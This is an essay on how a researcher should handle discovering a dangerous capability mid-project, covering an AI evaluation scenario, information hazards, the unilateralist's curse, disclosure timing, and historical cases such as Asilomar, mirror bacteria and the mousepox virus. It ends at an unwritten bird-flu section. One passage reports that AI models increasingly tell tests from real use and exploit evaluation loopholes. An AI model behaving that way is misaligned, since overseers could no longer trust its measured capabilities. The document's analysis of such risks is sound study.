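# What an individual researcher should do on discovering a dangerous capability mid-project

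## The situation and the choices it leaves

Researchers sometimes discover partway through a project that the virus, chemical method, software flaw or AI model they are working on can do serious harm. Biologists have had to deal with such discoveries since at least the early 1970s, and engineers who test new AI models now do too. The person who makes the discovery rarely has the authority to decide what happens next, but may be the only one who knows about it for a few hours or days.

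Suppose an engineer at an AI company runs a routine evaluation, a fixed set of test tasks, on an unreleased model. One task asks the model to break into a copy of a widely used computer system without human help. The model failed every time a month ago, but now it succeeds in four attempts out of five. Nobody set out to train it for this, and the engineer was not looking for it.

The engineer has found a dangerous capability, something a model, method or organism can do that could cause serious harm if people misused it or lost control of it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds in AI models, including cyber-offense, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to tell a test from real use. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme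 harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it acts against its makers' intentions. By that rule, the engineer does not have to show that anyone will misuse the model before taking the result seriously.

The same skill could help the company find weak points and repair them before criminals exploit them. Research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual use, but definitions vary. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting such finds to the US government, notes that US federal regulations have used the term for goods with both commercial and military applications, while other writers use it for anything with good and bad uses. When the proposal appeared, there was no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability, and many of the experts interviewed for it complained that the term was vague. The engineer may therefore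 have no list to check her result against.

What she knows creates an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Her test logs, which record how the model got in, are what he calls a data hazard. The news that a model can do this is an idea hazard, because proof that something is possible encourages others to try. Even a remark about published techniques can be an attention hazard, since it can save an attacker from having to search for them. A vague announcement may therefore still be unsafe. Heavy-handed secrecy can also draw attention, as it did when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom describes as dull, and it became a bestseller.

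The engineer has four decisions to make, and they are easy to run together:

- whether to pause the work;
- whom to tell;
- what to disclose, and in how much detail;
- what to do if the people in charge overrule her.

The researcher can stop her own test immediately, but she is one employee and can't pause the model's training by herself. Shevlane and colleagues hold that sufficiently worrying results justify delaying a training run or pausing one already under way, and they suggest that developers use the time to study where the capability came from, change the training, or train a weaker model instead. To get a pause like that, she has to escalate, which means passing the concern up to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. She can tell a supervisor without telling the public, and she can tell the public that a problem exists without releasing the logs. Under tiered access,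 for example, everyone gets a summary and only vetted people get the details. She can reverse some of these decisions, such as stopping a test, but not the publication of a method.

### A capability is not misconduct

The engineer may have nobody to accuse, unlike many whistleblowers, insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act. Shevlane and colleagues observe that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, display new capabilities that their developers often did not foresee. A company can follow all its own rules and still train a model able to break into computers. If the engineer and her manager disagree, it will probably be about how large the risk is and what it would take to reduce it. Treating that disagreement as an accusation is likely to make the manager defensive for no gain.

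She may also be wrong about the capability, because the model could have seen the answer in its training data or exploited a flaw in the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating capabilities as still nascent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a score can be too high or too low. They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks locking in useless measures and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. The engineer faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale and with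 less time to decide.

A mistaken alarm can do harm, as a case from biology shows. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and the journal agreed to their request to publish without the genetic sequence. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that other laboratories later received the organism and contradicted both the claim about the sequence and the claim about antitoxins. In the meantime, the secrecy had severely limited the number of groups who could work on a countermeasure.

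Lewis and colleagues still think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of the hazard is very valuable. Together, these points favour a quick second check by a trusted colleague before any step that is hard to reverse. It helps if the company has already decided what counts as a dangerous capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on that threshold while designing the test, since a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over a result that already exists.

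Other people may soon find the same capability. Unlike misconduct, which is specific to the organisation where it happened, a capability that comes out of widely used training methods will probably turn up elsewhere. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that the cost of matching a formerly leading model keeps falling, so more and more developers can obtain its abilities. Silence may gain time, but the engineer does not know how much, or who else is making the same choice.

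### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five groups, including hers, have reached the same result, and that any of them could release it. All five care only about the common good. Suppose too that release would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the result is about 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty.

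*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the effect that arises when several people can each take an action alone. The most optimistic of them decides, so the action happens more often than it should. If N agents each err with probability p, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's example, the agents are unselfish, and each sees the true value of the action plus a random error that averages zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking harm for benefit. With four agents, the chance of a mistaken release is about half.

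The 41% holds only if the groups err independently. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will be right or wrong together, and the figure falls back towards 10%. Real laboratories read the same papers and share many benchmarks, so the true figure is probably somewhere between the two. But shared errors also make second opinions less useful. A majority vote among five independent groups would wrongly approve release less than 1% of the time, but if all five share one error, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than one group's judgment.

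Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Deliberation.** The groups share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail because they may not know of one another, or because sharing the data is the very act in dispute.
- **Adjustment.** Each group asks what its estimate would be worth if every other group had judged the action less favourably, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids below his own valuation. In their worked example the estimate needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four, measured in standard deviations of the error.
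- **Deference.** Each group keeps its opinion but leaves the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If no vote is possible, it imagines how one would go. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought."

The same arithmetic applies when release would do good. If any one of five reviewers can veto it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that useful work never appears is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a real instance. The engineer could post the logs online, overriding everyone who would have held back, or delete them and say nothing, which would prevent her colleagues from learning whatever they could from them, including how to defend against the attack. Escalation avoids both mistakes, at least at first, because it lets other people's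 judgement count before anyone does something permanent.

One objection is that much progress came from people who defied the consensus. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would presumably have lost a vote among officials with the same clearance. They reply that people may remember the defiance that worked and forget the rest, and that a fairer imaginary vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. The second reply is more useful to the engineer, though she still has a lot of room to imagine voters who agree with her.

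Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but questions how often it applies in practice. He argues that a chemist who spots a promising drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

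People do not reliably correct for it. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often went ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Fear of sole blame discouraged them from acting, and it reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. The engineer is in a similar position, so she should not assume that she is more likely to err towards recklessness.

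### Publishing now or waiting

If the second check confirms the result, whether to publish it now depends on at least three things: how many months others will take to rediscover it, how likely misuse is in that time, and what defenders lose by not knowing.

Every figure in this example is invented. Others will find and publish the result in 12 months. The chance of serious misuse is 2% a month while the method is public and no protection exists, and 0.25% a month while the method is unpublished, because an attacker may find it privately. Defenders need 6 months from learning of the problem to put a fully effective protection in place. The comparison covers two years.

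If the engineer's company publishes now, the risk is 6 months at 2%, or 12%. If it waits, the risk is 12 months at 0.25%, or 3%, and then the same 6 months at 2% once somebody else publishes, for a total of 15%. Publishing now comes out ahead, because waiting only postponed the dangerous period. (Adding monthly chances overstates the totals slightly but leaves their order alone.) Changing one assumption at a time gives this:

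| Assumption changed | Risk if published now | Risk if withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12% | 15% |
| Others publish after 3 months | 12% | 12.75% |
| Misuse after publication is 4% a month | 24% | 27% |
| Nobody else publishes within two years | 12% | 6% |
| No protection is possible | 48% | 27% |

Doubling the rate of misuse does not change the answer, and neither does faster rediscovery. The answer reverses most sharply if defenders cannot use the knowledge, because publication then helps only attackers, by giving them an extra year. Very slow rediscovery also favours waiting. In coordinated disclosure, the company first warns only those who build the protection, and tells the public afterwards. If that is possible and nothing leaks, the risk falls to 1.5% (6 months at 0.25% a month).

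In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in similar terms why disclosure norms differ between fields. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and distribute the fix automatically, so disclosure tends to help defenders. For some viruses, however, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting the norms of computer security without checking whether a comparable fix exists.

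Shevlane and Dafoe also object to one of the inputs in the example, how soon another group would publish. Researchers often argue that publication does little harm because another group will soon publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision and have each researcher ask what choice she would want the whole field to make. The objection has force, since the 12 months in the example depend partly on other groups making the same calculation, and groups that expect somebody else to publish are more likely to publish themselves. It is weaker when the likely rediscoverer is an attacker, who won't follow the field's norms. Lewis and colleagues, writing on biotechnology, also distinguish between kinds of attacker. They think easily rediscovered information is reasonable to share when the likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, but risky to share when they are many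 and unskilled, because the unskilled ones might never have found it alone.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds this difference into a formal model of releasing an AI system. In the model, withholding gives skilled adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they can obtain a substitute faster than defenders can. Even then, withholding may be the better choice, because open release also equips casual wrongdoers who had no substitute. Commey compared four policies, from permanent control to nearly unrestricted release, across 2,048 combinations of illustrative inputs. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Giving defenders a head start may also do little. If they need two years on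 average to deploy a protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance of getting the protection in place first.

A warning can also reach competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose announcement of a dangerous capability also tells a competitor that the laboratory is probably ahead, which may lead the competitor to speed up. In the model, adding a confidential channel makes the competitor less likely to speed up after each public warning. Ding also finds that when a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of accident, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even after accounting for the faster race. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it gives the engineer a reason to leave performance figures out of a warning, though no good reason to withhold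 the warning.

She should not work through these estimates alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide on each restriction. Its members would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert. They would write down who could misuse the material and how, sign a public log of what they are withholding, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. In the invented example, that condition would be a working protection, because it would remove the main reason for withholding the method.

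## Stopping one's own experiment: Paul Berg in 1971 and mirror bacteria in 2024

In June 1971, a colleague telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment his laboratory was preparing. Berg had no review committee to turn to. He wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, and he had chosen SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. His group planned to join its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, would then put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, to get copies of the virus's genes for study.

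Mertz described the plan that month at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might escape and settle in people's intestines, and he called Berg on 28 June. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition," as quoted in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

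Time's article *Doomsday* reports that Berg at first saw no cause for Pollack's alarm, since many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects and early batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained it. But none of this evidence concerned a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes.

Mertz decided first, telling Berg that she would not pursue her original project. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that she regarded the danger as hypothetical but already had doubts about where genetic engineering might lead. She later said that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it.

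Berg spent the following months consulting people outside his group. He visited NIH virologists who worked on SV40, including Andrew Lewis, and spoke with Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had taken part in discussions about biological weapons. He also corresponded with Leon Kass, who wrote on the social consequences of the new biology. Lewis remembered Berg admitting that some of the scientists he had asked saw a line that nobody should cross until more was known. Berg then told his co-workers to postpone the work. Fredrickson dates this decision to the fall of 1971, and Yi dates it to the winter. Berg called Pollack to tell him and asked for his help organising a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

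Berg's co-worker David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to the plasmid in a test tube in October 1971, and the laboratory gave up only the next step, putting the joined DNA into living cells. In June 1972 Mertz used a newly isolated enzyme to make the same kind of molecule far more easily. She could have been the first person to show that bacteria would copy foreign genes, but she destroyed the molecules in a steriliser, as she told a questioner at a meeting that August.

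The credit went to Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. They adopted the technique Mertz had helped to develop and used it on bacterial genes in March 1973. By October, they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of that experiment only after it was complete and, according to Yi, was quite upset. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technology.

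### From one laboratory to a whole field

Berg's decision bound nobody else. After Boyer described his results at a conference in June 1973, two researchers from Cambridge, England, urged the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The participants still present the next morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study them, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Time reported that by then some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

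Berg gathered a small planning group in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore and nine others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, as Berg had planned to do. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

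About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned them about liability and government regulation, which, according to Fredrickson, made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and in the morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure.

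The general pause had therefore lasted about seven months. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the conditions for ending it. Researchers had to match containment to the estimated risk, on a scale of four levels, and to rely above all on bacteria and plasmids unable to survive outside the laboratory. Standards would start strict and change as knowledge improved.

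| Type of experiment | Request in July 1974 | Conditions agreed in 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal-virus DNA in bacteria (Berg's type) | Defer | Proceed with weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory |
| New antibiotic resistance in human pathogens | Defer | Proceed in a moderate- or high-risk laboratory |
| Fragments of mammalian DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Proceed with weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory |
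| Toxin genes | Defer | Keep deferring |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate request | Defer |

An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, which took effect immediately for its own laboratories and everyone it funded (NIH, 1976). According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), other federal agencies adopted them too, and most companies chose to comply. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

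### Whether the fear was justified

Reassuring evidence had begun to appear before the 1974 letter. At a first, smaller Asilomar meeting in January 1973, about 100 scientists reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any caused human cancer. Berg then tested his own staff and found that all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant that the virus had already entered their bodies, but none had fallen ill. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen.

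In their 1995 retrospective, *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Maxine Singer, an NIH molecular biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, reported that millions of experiments over twenty years had produced no documented hazard to public health. Scientists had also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so the new technique did not breach a natural barrier as completely as some had feared. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the technology as a whole was safe. They are weaker evidence about the experiments that most worried people in 1974, because researchers resumed those under rules meant to prevent accidents. They also help little in judging whether Berg was right to stop in 1971, because he had none of them then. Fredrickson thinks a fair judgment of Asilomar should leave out the later safety record altogether.

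Some scientists thought the fear was exaggerated. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to too little experience. Francis Black of Yale had raised a different objection in 1973. He argued that spending on safety would slow cancer research, and that the lives saved by the research might far outweigh even five or ten deaths.

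Critics also complained that scientists had judged their own case. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter to Asilomar demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose course had shaped Mertz's doubts. He offered to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as this model of scientific self-regulation more than any particular rule.

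The organisers also restricted the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. Most participants also did not discuss money. Stanford had applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and Boyer in November 1974, during the pause that both men had publicly supported. Berg knew about the application, and Yi cites evidence that he worried publicity about it would derail the talks on safety.

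Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. They add that openness helped scientists avoid restrictive national legislation, and that officials accepted rules they could loosen as knowledge grew. It is reasonable to call the engineering of human beings speculative, since it was a long way off in 1975, but that doesn't apply to a patent application already on file. They also don't explain why the meeting excluded military uses, which was a serious omission given that its subject was the risk of accidentally making microbes more dangerous.

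Berg was less sure in the middle of the controversy. In a March 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, he said that speaking out was right "in that time and place," but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms of these molecules. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make mirror-image proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

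Some biologists hoped to go on to build a whole mirror cell. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with other organisms. Mirror life could support an industry whose microbes never caught infections.

The same property came to look like the main danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning published in *Science* that December by 38 researchers including Church, argued that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immune system. Immune defences recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy body clears the ordinary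 bacteria that regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but a mirror bacterium that got in the same way might keep multiplying.

A mirror bacterium would probably not starve, because many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues, most of whom had begun as sceptics, could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Experiments support individual steps of the argument, but nobody can test the whole argument without building the organism.

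Adamala and colleagues state that some of those who signed had themselves held creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, though they do not name these people or list abandoned projects. Two signatories, writing in Think Global Health, add that some had spent years working toward the technology. They gave up a goal they judged to be at least ten years away, whereas Mertz already had the molecules in hand when she stopped.

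They asked others to accept the following limits:

- nobody should try to create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, and funders should refuse to pay for such work;
- nobody should make a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell;
- governments and others should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA.

They wanted no new restrictions on mirror-image drugs, and thought that most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue.

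The scientists at Asilomar resumed their work with weakened bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues reject that solution for mirror bacteria. They argue that once a weakened mirror bacterium exists, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy, and others could copy the method without the safeguards. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, likewise concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

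John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the signatories, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, though a signatory may overestimate how many people agree with him. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* mildly objects that the discussion has concentrated on dangers, and it discusses the opportunities as well. Adamala and colleagues had already answered the usual examples of these opportunities, arguing that chemists can make mirror drugs by other means, so the organism adds little benefit to offset the risk.

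The signatories set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose deputy director organised a series of international meetings. Cell biologists in Japan then held their own symposium in Tokyo on regulation, described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*. Official action has been slower. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that prevention was proving harder than one might expect. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research institute RAND that November, still described policy discussions as emerging and aimed to give officials a common understanding of the basic facts. Nearly two years after the warning, the pause seems to depend mainly on the restraint of researchers and their funders.

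### What made it possible to pause

Nobody could order Berg to continue. He ran his own laboratory and had other questions to work on, and Mertz could study SV40 by other means for her dissertation. Andrew Lewis had a harder time. In August 1971 Watson, by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples of hybrid viruses that Lewis considered hazardous, and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the danger and take precautions first. He sent the samples a month later, but pressed his superiors at NIH to require a signed agreement from anyone who received such viruses. They eventually did, though some recipients did not honour it.

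Commercial pressure made restraint even harder. In 1977 a researcher in a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher had mistaken approval for certification. In 2026 an evaluation at OpenAI continued despite warnings, in an industry with far more money at stake.

Berg's field was also small. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme, and scientists wrote to Stanford for plasmids, so eleven well-known people could reach most of those able to do the experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, publicly promised to stop his own work and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Berg and Singer say that everyone observed the moratorium, though many were unhappy about it. The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 were also a small group.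 An AI engineer whose result several companies could reproduce would find it much harder to get everyone to agree to a pause.

The 1974 signatories could also say what would end the pause, and they proposed a meeting within months to decide whether that condition had been met. A scientist who disagreed with them was giving up only half a year of work. The conditions for allowing mirror bacteria are much harder to meet. Adamala and colleagues would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, and they suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which can be done without making a mirror cell. Such studies could weaken the case for a ban, but the most direct test would require a mirror bacterium, which they want nobody to build.

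## Dangerous viruses and the decision to publish: mousepox and bird flu

Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw learned that their virus was dangerous only after they had made it, so they could not avoid the problem by stopping, as Paul Berg had. Jackson, a virologist at a government-sponsored pest-control centre in Canberra, and Ramshaw, an immunologist at the Australian National University, were trying to make a contraceptive for mice. Australia has a plague of mice about every four years, and *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) puts the cost to the grain industry at roughly $75 million each time.

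The researchers planned to infect mice with a modified mousepox virus that would make a female's immune system attack her own eggs. Mousepox does not harm people. An early version sterilised 70% of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two others, so they altered the virus again, hoping to get the immune response they wanted.

In January 1998 they gave the new version to ten mice of a strain that can survive even the deadliest known mousepox. All ten were dead by the end of the month. The researchers then tried it on vaccinated mice, and by November they knew that it killed 60% of them. (*Killer virus*, Nowak's report for *New Scientist*, gives the share as half.) "Oh, boy," Ramshaw said when Jackson told him. "What have we created here?"

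Both men thought of smallpox, a close relative of mousepox. Routine vaccination had ended after vaccines eradicated smallpox, so an emergency vaccination campaign would be the main defence if anyone released the virus. The dead mice suggested that a similar change might let smallpox overcome the vaccine. This was an inference from mice to people that nobody could responsibly test.

The result was less surprising than the newspapers later made it seem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that two committees had reviewed the proposal, one at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and one advising the government on genetic manipulation. The researchers had told them that the work might produce a virus that suppressed the immune system and killed the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted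 mousepox. According to Jackson, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. He adds that four earlier papers had described pox viruses altered in the same way. Lewis and colleagues, in their paper on biotechnology, cite another group at the same institution who thought the outcome so predictable that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

The review would have been a good time to agree on what to do if the unlikely result occurred. But the committees concentrated on containing the virus, and the researchers had to work out afterwards what to do with their findings.

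### Whom they asked, and why they published

Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues in Australia and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. Both experts understood what the result meant for biodefence, but neither saw a reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, and Nowak reports that the researchers consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper.

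The government did not object, because it found no violation of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The experiment passed that test easily, since the convention forbids making or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful or defensive justification, and a mouse contraceptive plainly has one. The government had established that the experiment was lawful, but not whether publishing it was wise. Henderson seems to have been uneasy about the wider problem. He told Nowak that open journals regularly published what amounted to blueprints for more harmful microbes, and that he could not figure out how to deal with it.

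The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001, three years after the first mice died and 27 months after the vaccine result. Cohen writes that the researchers were unsure how to handle the findings, or whether to publish them. Some of that time must have gone on ordinary laboratory work and writing, so they probably hesitated for less time than the dates suggest.

Jackson told Nowak that they wanted to warn the public that the technology existed, and to warn scientists that "it is not too difficult to create severe organisms." Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government was persuaded by a similar argument, that another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. This was a realistic worry in 2001, because many of the most promising new vaccines used viruses to carry genes that alter the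 immune response. Nowak explains that researchers had not been too concerned, since the evidence until then suggested that genetic changes always made viruses weaker. People doing that work could not guard against a danger they had never heard of, and there were far more of them than bioterrorists.

Bob Seamark, who ran the pest-control centre, called the policy "total disclosure." In *Cutting edge* (Seamark, 2001), he says the centre expected to anger some scientists, worry its sponsors and worsen the public quarrel about genetic modification. He believed the decision was right but admitted it was too early to be sure.

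The main objection was that a warning also alerts people who might misuse the discovery. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, as saying that making scientists aware of what their discoveries could do inevitably brought the same possibilities "to the attention of the unscrupulous." Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. The journal had published similar papers in 1996 and 1998, so a specialist might already have worked out the danger, but everyone else learned from the press coverage which finding mattered.

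That coverage began almost by accident shortly before publication, when Ramshaw gave *New Scientist* an interview on another subject and mentioned the forthcoming paper and what it implied for the smallpox vaccine. The magazine then prepared an article describing the virus as one step away from the ultimate bioweapon, which Jackson believes sensationalised the work. He and Ramshaw had consulted widely about the paper, but they seem to have had much less control over the publicity, which probably added more to the attention hazard than the paper did. They could have warned vaccine developers directly, before any journalist heard of the work.

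Lewis and colleagues are cautious about the decision to publish. A modified smallpox virus could threaten civilisation, and they think the mousepox result gave anyone who wanted to make one a large part of the knowledge they would need. They conclude that "raising the alarm" may need a stronger justification here than for a smaller hazard. They also mention stories of other researchers who got an alarming result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, those researchers kept a hazard from spreading but left other laboratories at risk of repeating the accident.

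Both sides could cite later events. Some experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox, and with prompting work on drugs. Mark Buller, an American researcher, was among those the warning drew to the search for treatments. In 2003 he deliberately made a similar mousepox virus that defeated the vaccine even more effectively, killing all the vaccinated mice he gave it to. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* cites a White House official who praised him for developing countermeasures in a completely safe mouse model. Buller told reporters that he had received hate mail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor*.

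The Australians faced hostility for their openness. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CSIRO stopped letting its staff give interviews and later ended the project early, because security concerns had overshadowed its original purpose. Public dislike of using viruses for pest control had added to the hostility.

A year later, Alistair Ramsay, another member of the team, still defended the decision to publish. By then someone had posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Ramsay told Parry (2002), in *Bioresearchers*, that after the attacks the balance of opinion might have been against publishing, but that it would still have been right to alert society. He did not think scientists should simply "publish and be damned," and he wanted them to help design a mechanism for handling unexpected findings. Malcolm Dando, an expert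 on biological weapons, proposed a system of ethical review with four levels, the fourth reserved for odd and unexpected results like the mousepox virus.

### Ten years of new committees

Journals and governments set up new reviews after 2001, but these rarely stopped publication. In 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals agreed that they might modify or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise the government but could not forbid anyone to publish.

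*Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) describes two early cases. In 2005 researchers submitted a paper to *Science* on their reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The board unanimously favoured publication, but the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had objected. Around the same time, the US health department opposed a paper on how terrorists might contaminate the milk supply. That paper's journal delayed it and then published it.

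Between 2004 and 2008, *Nature* and its sister journals received 74,000 biology papers and identified 28 as raising dual-use concerns. No journal had yet rejected a paper on security grounds. Satyanarayana takes this as a sign that the problem was small. It may also mean that editors did not recognise dangerous papers, since the mousepox paper had been treated as routine. Either way, a virologist with an alarming result in 2011 had good reason to expect a journal to print it in full.

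### Bird flu in 2011

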